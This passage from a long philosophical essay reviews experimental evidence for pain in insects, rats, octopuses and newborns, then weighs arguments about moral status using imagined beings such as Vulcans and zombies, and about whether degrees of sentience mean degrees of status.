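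Gibbons and colleagues designed their bumblebee experiment to require more than this. They tested 41 bees, one at a time, in an arena with four feeders. Two feeders held a 40% sugar solution, and the other two held a 10, 20, 30 or 40% solution, depending on the group. Coloured squares distinguished the two pairs. In the second half of the test, pads heated the first pair to 55°C. When all four feeders held the same solution, heating reduced the share of visits to that pair from 0.5 to 0.3. When the cool feeders held a weaker solution, the bees visited the hot ones more.

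The bees could not smell the sugar, and their landings without feeding fell from two or three per trip at the start of the test to about one at the end. So they were probably choosing by what they had learned about the colours. The trade-off therefore used memory and happened in the brain, not in the nerves of the feet or mouth. Gibbons and colleagues describe this as consistent with a capacity for pain, but not formal proof of it.

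Drives alone could also explain the behavior of these bees. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* offers such an explanation for a different experiment, in which an unexpected sip of sugar made bumblebees readier to approach ambiguous signals. Some had called this a positive emotion, but increased appetite would explain it equally well. In the hot-feeder experiment, the bee's brain might similarly store one value for sugar and another for heat, and add them up. DeGrazia's imaginary bee, which is conscious but has no good or bad feelings, might choose this way.

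Other observations of insects seem to suggest the opposite. In *Do insects feel pain?* (1984), Eisemann and colleagues collected reports of insects that ignored severe injuries. Insects walked on a crushed foot with no less force than before, a locust kept feeding while a mantis ate it, and male mantises kept mating while their partners ate them. Eisemann and colleagues knew of no insect that limped or nursed a wound. Such behavior is very strange if insects feel pain as mammals do.

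Reports of insects behaving normally after injury are weaker evidence against insect pain than they seem. A soldier in battle may not notice a wound, and an insect with hours to live might do better to eat or mate than to rest. An insect's lack of response to a crushed foot also tells us nothing about its response to heat, which it may detect through quite different receptors. But Eisemann and colleagues were right to ask for evidence of behaviour directed at the wound, and as late as 2017 *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* stated that nobody had reported prolonged grooming of an injury in bees.

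Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, then tested the claim that insects never tend an injury by touching one antenna of each bee with a 65°C probe. For the next two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna more than the other one, and more than bees touched with a cool probe groomed theirs. The claim is therefore false as a generalization about insects, though bees may still mind a burn while locusts hardly mind being eaten. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* reports similar behavior in crustaceans, including prawns that rub an antenna against the tank wall when it has acid on it, and hermit crabs that groom their abdomens after shocks there have driven them out of their shells.

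### Wanting, liking and the brainstem

Almost all the tests so far measure what an animal will do to get or escape something. Kent Berridge, who worked on the experiments with unnoticed faces, calls this "wanting" and distinguishes it from "liking", the pleasure reaction itself. He uses quotation marks because he thinks both can occur unconsciously.

Berridge measures liking by facial reactions. When a few drops of sugar solution run into a rat's mouth, the rat licks its lips and paws. When the drops are bitter, it gapes and shakes its head. Human babies make comparable faces. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all of the dopamine in some rats' brains, after which the rats no longer sought food and would have starved without tube feeding. These rats still showed normal facial reactions to sugar, so they apparently liked it without wanting it.

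The reverse also happens. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge published in 2013, rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they shrank from the lever. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies crave salt. When the rats next saw the lever, they rushed over and nibbled it, although the solution had always tasted disgusting to them.

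An animal's choices are uncertain evidence of its feelings. A rat may be strongly drawn to a chamber without having enjoyed it, and a rat with too little dopamine to seek relief may still be miserable. Avoidance and displeasure usually occur together, but trade-off and place-preference experiments can show only avoidance. Measures of the reaction itself, such as grooming in Crook's octopuses or facial expressions in rats, provide some of the missing evidence, though a rat could also make the same expression without feeling anything.

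In 1978, Grill and Norgren reported on rats in which they had cut all connections between the brainstem and the forebrain. These rats made almost exactly the same facial movements as intact rats, licking at sugar and gaping at bitter quinine. They also took in less sugar when their stomachs were full. But they never went looking for food, and they did not learn to reject a taste that had made them ill. The brainstem can therefore sort tastes into good and bad without the forebrain, and even adjust the sorting to the body's needs.

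Grill and Norgren's experiment doesn't show whether the rats' response is a very simple first-order caring or an elaborate reflex. The same uncertainty applies to the other experiments, because an expression that looks like disgust in an intact animal may come from mechanisms that would produce it whether or not the animal felt disgust.

### Children born without most of the cortex

In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argues that the upper brainstem brings together an animal's needs, the things around it and its possible actions, and that this is enough for a basic form of consciousness. In his view, the cortex adds detail and thought.

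Part of Merker's evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of the cortex is destroyed before birth, often by a stroke, and fluid fills the space. He joined an internet group for their families and spent a week with five of the children, aged from ten months to five years. As well as being awake, they smiled and laughed, and they fussed, cried and arched their backs when something displeased them. They had favourite toys, tunes and people, and they were livelier with their families than with strangers.

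If these children feel what they seem to feel, then neither pleasure nor distress needs language, planning or a reflective self. Sceptics have two main replies. The first is that many of the children keep fragments of cortex, usually at the back of the brain. Merker answers that the fragments are often abnormal and don't match the children's abilities. For example, the children typically hear better than they see, although the surviving tissue is mostly in visual areas.

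The other reply is that loving parents see feelings in movements that express none. This may well happen, and a week's visit is not a controlled study. But preferring one tune to another requires learning, which Grill and Norgren's rats could not do with tastes, so comparing the children to those rats understates what the children can do. Merker's account makes it likely that some children with very little cortex have feelings. It is less clear that the brainstem alone could produce feelings in an ordinary adult, because a brain that grows without a cortex may organise itself differently.

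### Pain in newborn babies

Babies say their first words at about a year, and most do not recognise themselves in a mirror until about eighteen months, but they react to injury from birth. Even so, into the 1980s many doctors doubted that newborns felt pain and operated on them with little anaesthetic. In a small trial published in 1987, Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green added the opioid fentanyl to the light anaesthetic that premature babies received for heart surgery. The babies given fentanyl released fewer stress hormones and had fewer complications. The trial rightly changed medical practice, but it did not prove that the babies felt pain, because stress hormones also rise in anaesthetised adults who feel nothing.

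Brain scans provide somewhat more direct evidence. Goksan and colleagues (2015), in *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*, pressed a blunt, mildly painful probe against the feet of ten adults and ten babies less than a week old. Of the 20 brain regions that became active in the adults, 18 also became active in the babies, including the anterior cingulate and the insula, but none of these 18 is active only in pain. The two exceptions were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex. Corder and colleagues' mice seemed to need cells in the amygdala to mind a pinprick, so its apparent inactivity in the babies could suggest that they felt the probe without minding it. However, with only ten babies, the scans could easily have missed some activity.

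Babies also learn from being hurt. Taddio and colleagues (2002) studied 21 newborns whose mothers had diabetes, and who therefore had repeated heel pricks for blood tests in their first day or so. While a nurse later cleaned the skin on the back of the hand before drawing blood, these babies grimaced more than 21 others who had not had the pricks. They also reacted more strongly to the needle. They had apparently come to expect pain to follow the cleaning. Spinal learning does not explain this well, because the earlier pricks were to the heel and the cleaning was on the hand.

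Facial expressions are an uncertain guide to feeling even in infants. In a trial that Slater and colleagues published in 2010, newborns given a little sugar solution before a heel prick grimaced less than those given only water, but their brains responded just as strongly to the prick. The sugar may have removed the unpleasantness but not the sensation, as some people report of morphine, or it may have reduced the grimacing but not the pain. Neither facial expressions nor this measure of brain activity can distinguish between these possibilities.

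Given everything else known about babies, the most plausible view is still that a newborn minds a heel prick. Its reactions are organised and depend on experience, and they come from a brain that already uses much of what adult brains use in pain. None of this requires the baby to know that it is the one hurting.

### Which kind of caring the behaviour shows

First-order caring is the simplest explanation of most of these results, at least for mammals. A rat with an injured nerve licks the paw, leaves its preferred darkness to protect it, and returns to a place where it had relief. Healthy rats do not behave this way, and morphine reduces several of these behaviours together, as it reduces distress in people. An unfelt process would have to produce all the same behaviour as a feeling, through brain structures like those active in human pain. Octopuses pass similar tests with a very different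 brain. For crabs and bees, the evidence comes mostly from trade-offs and grooming, which unfelt values might also explain, and that alternative is a serious one.

A higher-order theorist can accept every result and still deny that the animals feel anything, because the tests show which brain processes guide behaviour but not which of those processes are conscious.

Second-order caring is harder to test than it seems. In King and colleagues' experiment, clonidine relieved the rats' pain but left the nerve injured. This does not show that the rats wanted the feeling itself to stop, because a rat does not know that its nerve is still damaged. On Carruthers's account of the bee sting, the rat dislikes something it perceives in its paw, and after the drug it no longer perceives it. A rat would choose the same chamber whether it wanted its paw or its experience to be different.

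Pharmacologists have trained rats to press one lever after a drug that makes people anxious and another after salt water, so rats can use their own internal states as signals. This doesn't show that rats have attitudes towards their experiences, since the signal could be a pounding heart. To show that, an experiment would have to give the animal separate information about its body and its feeling and test which it acted on, which none of the experiments described here does.

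These experiments provide even less evidence about reflective caring. An octopus that avoids a chamber five hours after an injection has remembered something, but it need not have judged that its comfort is important. The results do not show that animals lack such judgements either, because the tests gave them no way to express one. A chimpanzee or an elephant might consider some things important for years, and a choice between two chambers would not reveal it.

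## Which capacities give a being moral status

A rat with a sore paw perceives, feels, learns and wants things, so its moral status could depend on any of these capacities or on several together. Philosophers try to separate them by imagining beings that have some of these capacities and lack others, then asking whether it would be wrong to kill them.

### The imagined beings

The zombies in Simon's argument are like humans but have no experience, so we can use them to test whether moral status requires consciousness. If a zombie matters for its own sake, then intelligence or agency can give a being moral status without experience.

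Chalmers uses philosophical Vulcans to isolate valence. These beings consciously perceive, think and act, but nothing ever feels good or bad to them. (The Vulcans of *Star Trek*, by contrast, presumably feel pain and have learned to control their emotions.) A philosophical Vulcan would not eat a good meal for enjoyment, but it might care reflectively about a scientific problem and work on it for decades because it judged the problem important.

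Carruthers imagined a man called Phenumb, who is a partial Vulcan because he can feel pain but has no feelings accompanying his desires. His desires can therefore be frustrated without the unpleasantness that usually comes with frustration.

Philosophers have imagined beings that have some mental capacities but lack others. Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers have desires and emotions about the weather but never act on them. Chalmers adds an extreme version that also lacks feelings and motivation. He also describes pure thinkers, which have conscious thoughts about subjects such as mathematics but no senses, feelings or motivation. The simplest of these beings is a blob on the ocean floor that experiences brightness now and then and nothing else.

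| Being | Experience | Thought | Good or bad feelings | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zombie | None | Without experience | None | Without experience |
| Vulcan | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| Phenumb | Yes | Yes | Pain, but no feelings about his desires | Yes |
| Weather Watcher (Strawson's) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Desires, but no action |
| Weather Watcher (extreme) | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| Pure thinker | Thoughts only | Yes | None | None |
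| Blob | Brightness only | None | None | None |

No known human is a Vulcan, but some people lack some of the feelings that Vulcans lack. People with congenital insensitivity to pain cannot feel physical pain. Chalmers cites Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with pain insensitivity who also feels little or no suffering, fear, anxiety or sadness. She has plenty of good feelings, so she resembles a Vulcan only in lacking most bad ones. In anhedonia, a syndrome associated with major depression, people lose much or all of their ability to feel pleasure, though some accounts emphasize their loss of motivation more. Cameron's life plainly matters as much as anyone's, but she enjoys it, so her case does not settle whether Vulcans have moral status.

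### Whether a Vulcan's life matters

Chalmers tests his judgements by imagining a runaway trolley that will kill whoever is on one of two tracks. He is fairly confident that he would save one human over five zombies, but he doesn't know what to think when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. His judgements about Vulcans are much firmer. He thinks it would be wrong to kill five of them to save one human, and "monstrous" to kill even one to save an hour of travel. He would not want to become a Vulcan, because its experience is so much poorer than a human's, but he thinks killing one is roughly as bad as killing a human.

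He supports this judgement with an argument about people whose feelings are all very faint:

1. People with a very narrow emotional range matter about as much as anyone else.
2. They differ only slightly from Vulcans.
3. So slight a difference cannot make a huge moral difference.
4. So Vulcans matter about as much as anyone else.

Someone could reject step 1 and say that these people matter only a fraction as much. But that would imply that actual people who feel less joy and suffering than others also matter less, and Chalmers calls that view monstrous too.

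Step 3 is more doubtful. A parallel argument could start with people whose experience of every kind is very faint and conclude that zombies matter about as much as anyone else, which Chalmers is inclined to deny. If he can say that having even the faintest experience makes a great moral difference, his opponents can say the same about having even the faintest feeling, because nothing can feel better or worse to a person who has no feelings at all. Chalmers's argument therefore works against anyone who thinks that moral status rises in proportion to emotional range, but not against someone who thinks that any feeling at all is enough.

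Chalmers tentatively concludes that consciousness of any kind is necessary and sufficient for partial moral status, and that cognitive consciousness, the experience of thinking, is necessary and sufficient for full status. Vulcans and pure thinkers would then have full status. The blob would have partial status, though he is unsure about that. He expects animals to be a problem for this view, because if some of them think consciously, he may have to add further conditions for full status. Newborns pose the opposite problem, because a newborn that feels pain but has no conscious thoughts yet would have only partial status, and adding conditions would make full status even harder to reach.

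### Whether anything can be good for a Vulcan

In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, the philosopher Smithies agrees that zombies have no moral status, but thinks that Vulcans have none either. He suspects that people who feel sure that Vulcans have moral status have not fully imagined them. A motorcyclist under an anaesthetic that numbs every sensation can still be pleased that he survived his crash. A Vulcan could not be pleased about anything, so it is a mistake to imagine a Vulcan scientist as quietly satisfied with her results. A Vulcan would also never feel a desire as people do, since Smithies thinks that feeling a desire partly means enjoying the thought of having what one wants.

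Smithies also thinks the trolley cases fail to separate moral status from indirect importance. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to shorten a commute, even if the forest has no moral status, and killing Vulcans could be monstrous in the same way. Chalmers answers that even if we stipulate that a Vulcan's death affects nobody else, killing it still seems about as bad as killing a human. This is a good answer as long as people can keep the stipulation in mind.

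Smithies's main argument does not rely on trolleys:

1. A being has moral status only if its life can go well or badly for it.
2. A being's life can go well or badly for it only if it has desires, or similar attitudes, that give it reasons to act.
3. Such attitudes give it reasons to act only by disposing it to feel pleasure in what it wants.
4. Vulcans never feel pleasure.
5. So Vulcans have no moral status.

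Step 2 is a version of the resonance constraint. Peter Railton, who gave it its best-known statement, held that what is good for a person must be something they would find attractive to some degree, at least if they were rational and aware. To support this step, Smithies describes a more sophisticated blob than the one that sees only brightness. It has perceptions and can think "That is red", but it doesn't care whether red things are there or whether it goes on existing. Putting something red in front of this blob would not do it a favour, and Smithies thinks that destroying it would not harm it.

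Chalmers is reluctant to accept the constraint. He thinks consciousness can be good for a being that has no attitude to it, and that a blob would probably find its experience attractive if it were rational enough. The second reply is weak, because a blob that could assess its own experience would be a very different creature. The two philosophers also disagree partly because they have different blobs in mind. Smithies's blob can think, and Chalmers holds that a thinking blob has moral status, perhaps even full status, so he can't easily concede that Smithies's blob lacks it.

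For step 3, Smithies turns to Quinn's man with the radios, whom Bain used to show that a mere impulse doesn't give anyone a reason to act. Smithies thinks the man lacks a reason because he takes no pleasure in the thought of the radios being on. This doesn't make all motivation selfish. A mother who wants her son to be well enjoys the thought of his being well, but she wants his good, not her own enjoyment.

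Chalmers replies that the man with the radios does want them on and has a weak reason to turn them on. In any case, Vulcans differ from him because they judge their goals to be important. Chalmers also cites Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking, which makes motivation without feeling more plausible. Smithies answers that a judgement of value cannot supply a reason by itself. It justifies nothing unless something supports it, and then it only passes that support on. But Chalmers points out that the same reasoning would threaten justified beliefs about mathematics. Some beliefs may need no further support, or may support one another.

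Chalmers has the stronger argument about reasons. A Vulcan who sees a child drowning surely has a reason to pull her out, whatever the Vulcan feels. But that reason concerns what is good for the child, so it does not show that anything is good for the Vulcan, and a Vulcan that judged something to be good for itself might be mistaken. Smithies could therefore give up step 3 as a claim about all reasons and still defend the narrower claim that a life without feelings cannot go well or badly for the one who lives it.

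Even this narrower claim would leave Vulcans without moral status only if moral status requires welfare (step 1). In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues that it does not, because autonomy can give moral status to a being without welfare. If he is right, a Vulcan's refusal to be killed could matter because the Vulcan directs its own life, even if that life is never good or bad for it.

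### Whether zombies must come in with Vulcans

Smithies also asks why zombies lack moral status. If a desire is only a disposition to act in ways that would bring something about, then zombies have desires too. So anyone who grants Vulcans moral status because they have goals of this kind seems committed to granting it to zombies. Chalmers answers that goals matter only in a conscious being, because only to such a being is anything meaningful. He calls this explanation speculative, and Smithies thinks it still leaves open why a goal needs consciousness in order to matter, if that consciousness need not be pleasant or unpleasant.

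The philosopher Luke Roelofs offers a middle position, motivational sentientism, on which a being has moral status if and only if it can have conscious states that motivate it. Vulcans qualify because they consciously judge things to be valuable and act on those judgements. Zombies and the blob do not qualify. Chalmers finds this much more plausible than the view that feelings are necessary, but he worries that it would exclude pure thinkers, though he admits that a being that thinks about mathematics all day may well want to do so.

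Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, doubts that the middle position is stable. DeGrazia imagines angels that have no feelings and do what is right simply because it is right, and denies that they have anything at stake. Shepherd finds this somewhat compelling, but he also finds it hard to believe that a Vulcan's mental life has no value, so he looks for an explanation of why experience without valence should matter.

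A being's moral status does not seem to depend on how much experience it has. Shepherd agrees with the philosopher Andrew Lee that a creature with only a slight experience of brightness adds nothing of value to an otherwise empty world. He then imagines lab-grown brain tissue that has vivid and varied visual experiences but no thoughts or feelings. The tissue still seems to have no interests, or none beyond those of a plant. If one experience of this kind has no value for a being, it is unclear why having many more would.

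Shepherd next considers Birch's proposal that a Vulcan has interests because it can reflect on and endorse its goals, and that consciousness adds to its moral status because it experiences their success or failure. But a zombie can also register that its plan has failed, and Shepherd cannot see why registering this has to be conscious. The best explanation he finds is that consciousness puts a being directly in touch with valuable things. But knowledge also puts a being in touch with them, and a zombie could apparently know that a painting is beautiful or that a sacrifice was noble.

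Roelofs replies that empathy with a zombie is always a mistake, because zombies claim to feel things they do not feel. Shepherd answers by combining the two thought experiments into a zombie Vulcan, which need not claim any feelings. It could ask people to respect its plans and values, exactly as a conscious Vulcan would, and Shepherd finds no good reason to listen to one and not the other.

He concludes that people who grant moral status to Vulcans should feel some pressure to grant it to zombies, though he thinks each of the three positions is still reasonable. But someone who is certain that zombies do not matter has a reason to doubt that Vulcans do, which is roughly how Smithies argues. Which way a person reasons depends on which judgement they are surer of, and Chalmers is considerably surer about Vulcans.

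### Whether plants have interests

The philosopher David Benatar approaches the question through interests, and distinguishes five kinds:

1. Functional interests belong to anything with a function. Oil is good for a car.
2. Biotic interests are the functional interests of living things, whose functions come from within and not from a designer. Water is good for a fern.
3. Conscious interests are those of any being that feels or perceives.
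4. Sapient interests are those of a being that can also think.
5. Self-conscious interests are those of a being that is also aware of itself.

In nature, each kind of interest after the first builds on the one before, and Benatar thinks the boundaries between them are blurred. He treats this order as a fact about the world, not a conceptual truth, so he can allow that an artificial being might be conscious without being alive. The kinds of interest accumulate, so a being that can think may have an interest in mental stimulation as well as in avoiding pain.

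Benatar thinks that moral status begins with conscious interests. A drought is bad for a fern, but not in the morally relevant sense, because the fern is not conscious and so cannot care what happens to it. He accepts that this may look like assuming what he has to prove, but replies that every justification has to stop somewhere. He also challenges people who think that a fern's interests count for a little. If the interests of humans and animals always outweigh the fern's, counting the fern's interests makes no practical difference. Otherwise, these people have to find a case in which harming a fern is wrong for the fern's own sake.

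Benatar's explanation fits some conscious beings better than others. The blob is a subject, but it doesn't care about anything. If a plant lacks moral status because it doesn't care about anything, the blob should lack it too. If being a subject is enough, the plant's inability to care doesn't explain why it lacks moral status. Benatar also points to the vividness and urgency of pain, which is a good reason to think that a burned calf has moral status, but the blob's flicker of brightness has no urgency.

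Two recent theories of moral status start from agency. In *Fellow Creatures*, Christine Korsgaard argues, following Kant, that people treat what they choose for themselves as worth choosing, and that this commits them to respecting the good of other creatures that pursue their own good. In *Justice for Animals*, Martha Nussbaum argues that it is unjust to wrongfully thwart a creature's significant striving. Both theories cover only creatures that can feel, and in *Boundaries of Consideration*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) asks why they require sentience as well as agency.

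Godfrey-Smith finds the restriction hard to derive from agency alone. He describes an experiment in which evening primroses made their nectar sweeter within three minutes of being exposed to a recording of a flying bee. The flowers vibrated at the frequencies of the bee's sound, so they may work as ears. The plant seems to pursue its own good by tracking its surroundings and responding to them. Korsgaard concedes that if plants differ from animals only in degree, they too might have a good of the morally relevant kind. Nussbaum contrasts a felt attraction to what is good with a mechanical movement towards it, but Godfrey-Smith thinks some organisms do more than react mechanically and still feel nothing.

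He himself holds that agency without sentience does not matter morally, but that in complex sentient beings such as humans it matters a great deal, and not just because of how it feels. For example, people object to others running their lives even when this would make them happier. He admits that it is untidy for agency to count for so much in one case and nothing in the other. This untidiness is tolerable, since a signature on a contract also has force only when the signer is competent, and no one concludes from this that signatures never matter.

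### A welfare level of zero

A being that is conscious but feels nothing good or bad is a problem for the view that moral status depends on welfare. *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (van der Deijl, 2025) argues in reply that such a being has a level of welfare, which happens to be zero.

Van der Deijl imagines Constanze, whose illness has left her with experience that has no overall value for her, positive or negative. Doctors could easily cure her, and they would wrong her if they refused. So she has moral status, but it cannot come from the value her consciousness has for her, since that value is zero. Nor can it come from an immediate capacity for good and bad experiences, because her illness has removed that capacity. Treatment could restore it, but a frozen embryo or a computer could also acquire it after enough changes, and van der Deijl does not want to give either of them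 moral status now.

Perhaps Constanze has moral status because she still has the parts of the brain that produce such experiences. Van der Deijl challenges this with the case of El, who has to stay awake during an operation. Doctors could either give her a drug that switches off the brain centres that make experiences pleasant or unpleasant, or remove those centres and put them back afterwards exactly as they were. El's experience would be the same either way, so van der Deijl finds it hard to believe that she would keep her moral status with the drug and lose it with the surgery.

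He concludes that consciousness is enough for moral status because it makes it good, bad or neutral to be someone. Being Constanze is neutral, like scoring zero in an exam, whereas a robot without experience is like someone who never sat the exam. If engineers could give a happy conscious life either to the robot or to a conscious being whose experience had always been neutral, he thinks passing over the conscious being would be unfair to it. On this view, even a creature whose only experience was occasionally seeing blue would have moral status. Shelly Kagan, who came up with this example, suspects that such bare experience may not be enough.

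The examples make a strong case for Constanze and El, but both are people who used to have good and bad feelings. Van der Deijl thinks it would make no difference if Constanze had been born in her neutral state. That is plausible for a human baby, whom most people would want to cure, but less so for Kagan's creature. Someone who agrees with Smithies can say that the creature, too, is like someone who never sat the exam.

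Dreamless sleep is also a difficulty for van der Deijl. A woman who is sleeping without dreaming has no experience, so for the moment she seems to have no level of welfare, but she obviously keeps her moral status. If she keeps it because she can wake up and have experiences again, then a capacity matters after all, and van der Deijl would have to say how easily a being must be able to exercise it.

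### How far to trust judgements about such beings

The choice between these views may affect how people treat AI systems. Chalmers thinks AI systems might come to perceive and think consciously before any of them feel pleasure or pain. People who think moral status requires feelings would treat these systems as tools, and might build them without feelings to avoid causing harm. On Chalmers's view, the systems could have full moral status, and using them as tools could be a moral catastrophe. He adds that suffering would still matter greatly in any system capable of it.

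Even specialists make conflicting judgements about imagined beings. Kagan describes a scientist who is about to cut open a small robot while its mother begs her to stop. The robots are not conscious, but Kagan has no doubt that going ahead would be wrong. Uriah Kriegel thinks that anyone who sees harm in rearranging metal plates is confused, and that words like "desperately" in the story lead readers to imagine feelings the robots don't have. Shepherd recommends being less confident when judgements conflict like this, and asking whether something other than the truth could explain them.

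The judgement about Vulcans could well come from habit. People learned to respect others in a world where every humanlike being they met had feelings as well as thoughts. They may be responding correctly to the Vulcan's thoughts and goals, or they may be extending that respect to a case it does not fit. One way to find out would be to keep the Vulcan's mind the same and change everything else, for instance by putting it in a grey box with a printer. If people then felt less wish to protect it, its human appearance probably explained much of the original judgement. Smithies's blob resembles this test, but it also lacks goals and a wish to survive, so it cannot show which change made it seem less important.

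Godfrey-Smith also doubts the thought experiment because he is not convinced that a being with such a gap in its experience could behave much as humans do. He thinks the possibility is more worth considering in simple animals. He also questions what a judgement about moral status could be evidence of. In his view, people discover which beings are sentient, but they decide which beings to give moral consideration, and they can do so more or less reasonably. On this view, a gut reaction to an imaginary being has no special authority and is one commitment among others, which people can revise to treat similar cases alike.

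People can still learn something about what they already value from their judgements about imagined beings. Someone who would refuse to kill a Vulcan even after taking Smithies's warnings seriously probably does not think that only feelings matter. But the claim that a particular being has full moral status needs more support than such a judgement provides. The judgement about Constanze is more secure than the one about Vulcans because it resembles judgements people make about actual patients, and because the reason for curing her does not depend on imagining her mind in detail.

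Uncertainty about such cases can affect what people should do. Despite his doubts about zombies, Chalmers would in practice save the planet of zombies and let the chicken die. If there is one chance in a thousand that each zombie matters as much as a chicken, then a planet of eight billion zombies has the same expected importance as eight million chickens. But the same calculation works for plants. If the chance is one in a million for each blade of grass, a field with a hundred million blades has the same expected importance as a hundred chickens. Anyone who reasons this way about zombies needs to explain why the chance for grass is even smaller, or why some chances are too small to count.

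## Whether degrees of sentience mean degrees of moral status

Suppose a chicken is less sentient than a human, but both suffer and both matter for their own sake. The claim that the chicken matters less can mean at least three things:

1. The chicken has less at stake, because its life cannot go as well or as badly for it as a human's can.
2. The chicken's stakes count for less. Even if its pain is exactly as bad for it as some human pain, relieving it is less important.
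3. The chicken has fewer or weaker rights, so people may harm it for benefits that would not justify harming a human.

Someone who accepts the claim about stakes can reject the other two. They would then have to give a chicken's pain the same weight as an equal human pain, although they might expect the worst human pains to be worse than the worst chicken pains.

### A worked example

The first claim concerns a being's welfare range, the distance between the best and the worst its life can be for it at a given time. To use invented numbers, if the human range is 1, an animal might have a range of 0.3 and a status weight of 0.5. Each unit of its welfare would then count half as much as a unit of a human's.

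A treatment could lift either a human or the animal from its worst possible state to the middle of its range. The human would gain 0.5 units and the animal 0.15. If equal units count equally, the animal's gain matters 30% as much as the human's, so helping four such animals would be better than helping one human. The status weight halves the animal's gain to 0.075, or 15% of the human's, so it would take seven animals to outweigh one human.

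Multiplying the two numbers is not always correct. If the human and the animal each have a toothache that is bad by 0.1 units, the animal's narrower range is irrelevant, because 0.1 already measures how bad the pain is. The status weight could still reduce the importance of the animal's pain to 0.05, but multiplying by 0.3 as well would count the narrower range twice.

The status weight can also cause double counting. If it is 0.5 only because the animal's feelings cover a narrower range, the animal's treatment is discounted twice for the same difference. This may not happen if the weight is 0.5 because the animal cannot plan or reason, since the range and the weight may then reflect different facts. A theorist who set the weight equal to the range would value the animal's treatment at 0.3 × 0.3, or 9% of the human's.

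It is sometimes right to count the same fact twice. Frailty makes an old man more likely to fall and makes each fall more harmful, so his doctor is right to consider it both times. But anyone who gives an animal lower moral status because its emotional range is narrow has to explain why that range matters beyond limiting how much the animal can gain or lose.

Rights work differently from either number. An experiment might lower the animal's welfare by 0.2 and raise a human's by 0.15. With equal weights, it does more harm than good. With the status weight of 0.5, the harm counts as only 0.1, and the experiment seems justified. If the human would gain 0.3 instead, even equal weights would favour the experiment, but a right not to be used in this way could still forbid it.

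### Whether equal suffering counts equally

Singer argues that animals' interests count as much as similar human interests, though animals often have less at stake. According to his principle of equal consideration of interests, "pains of the same intensity and duration are equally bad", whoever feels them. He thinks a human dying of cancer probably suffers more than a mouse with cancer, because the human remembers more, looks ahead and understands what is happening. He also thinks the life of a being that can plan for its future may be more valuable than one that cannot. His principle therefore does not require people to treat mice and humans alike.

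Shelly Kagan argues in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) that moral status comes in degrees because the features that give a being moral status, such as its capacities for welfare and rational choice, come in degrees. In his view, beings with more of these features should count for more unless there is some special reason to think otherwise. A unit of welfare then counts for more in a being with higher status. Kagan suggests that about six levels of status would be enough in practice, and that people would usually have to assign an animal to a level by its species or a larger group.

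Kagan also has an argument about equality. Suppose a mouse's welfare can reach at most 10 on a scale on which a human's can reach 100. A mouse at 9 is living almost as well as a mouse can, while a human at 10 is doing terribly. If the worse off have priority, we must apparently help the mouse first, which Kagan finds impossible to take seriously. He avoids this result by adjusting welfare for moral status. The philosopher Tatjana Višak uses similar cases to argue that the mistake is in theories of welfare that make mice so much worse off than people. One could also reject priority for the worse off, at least between species. Singer's principle does not include that priority, so the case gives him little reason to accept a hierarchy.

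In 2008, DeGrazia discussed, without committing himself to it, a sliding scale of moral status on which beings with more complex thoughts, emotions and social lives would receive more consideration. He and Joseph Millum reject the idea in *Moral Status*, a chapter of their later book on bioethics. They ask why being a person should affect the importance of suffering. If a cat and a woman suffer equally, the woman has no more at stake in that suffering, so some other difference would have to make hers more important, and they find none that does.

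DeGrazia and Millum also argue that a sliding scale of moral status would rank humans as well as animals. If monkeys rank above turtles because they are more complex, more complex people should rank above less complex people. A model with only two levels, one for persons and one for all other sentient beings, avoids ranking persons. But its defenders have to explain why greater complexity gives a person higher status than a dog but does not give a dog higher status than a mouse.

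Kagan can answer that moral status comes in broad levels, so small differences don't affect it, just as children of slightly different ages can be in the same school year. This would give ordinary adults equal status despite their differences. It would not do the same for someone like Fred, whom DeGrazia and Millum imagine as having a severe cognitive disability that will always prevent him from understanding his life as a story with a past and a future. Kagan has suggested that such a man has a higher status than an animal because he could have been a person. It is hard to see why what Fred could have been should make his headache more important today. Equal consideration explains more simply why his headache matters as much as anyone else's.

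Yet DeGrazia and Millum accept a version of the claim about rights. In their example, a country conscripts Abe, a former rower who has just become a father, to train for the Olympics. This would wreck the family life he has planned, even if it benefited the country more than it harmed him. They think persons have rights because their long-term projects need protection from such trade-offs. Beings with some awareness of themselves over time also have rights, but these are easier to override. Sentient beings that live from moment to moment generally have none, so a family may kill disease-carrying rodents in its house if other methods have failed.

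On this account, rights do not depend on how much a being can feel. An animal with no sense of its past or future would have no right against a harmful trade-off, even if it were in agony, though its agony would count fully in any calculation. Newborns also lack this sense, so DeGrazia and Millum argue for a separate reason to give them rights. This makes the theory more complicated than its explanation of Abe's rights suggests.

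Jeff McMahan draws a similar line in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). Persons fall under a morality of respect, which makes killing them wrong even when it would produce more good overall. For other sentient beings, the wrongness of killing depends on the strength of their interest in continuing to live. McMahan measures this interest by how much good their future holds and how closely memories, intentions and expectations connect them to it. If a mouse has a pleasant month ahead but cannot think about that month and will hardly remember today, it has only a weak interest in living through it. This makes killing the mouse less serious, but not necessarily hurting it, since the pain of a burn does not depend on what the mouse expects next month.

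### Whether less thought means less suffering

Many philosophers assume that a more intelligent being can suffer more. A woman waiting for an operation, for example, may dread it for weeks and later regret agreeing to it. She can also feel humiliated by depending on nurses, or guilty about the children she left at home. Peter Vallentyne adds that humans probably have more of the neurons and receptors involved in pain and pleasure than mice do, and that human thinking amplifies both feelings.

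However, thought can also relieve suffering. Donald Broom, an animal welfare scientist, argues that pain may sometimes be a worse problem for animals with less cognitive ability, because they have fewer ways of coping with it. A person in a dentist's chair can tell herself that the drilling will be over in five minutes and will save her tooth, but a dog at the vet doesn't know why someone is hurting it or that the pain will stop. In *Animal Pain and Welfare* (2011), Sahar Akhtar makes the related argument that if a being cannot look forward to a time without pain, it has nothing better to weigh the pain against, so the pain may take up its whole experience.

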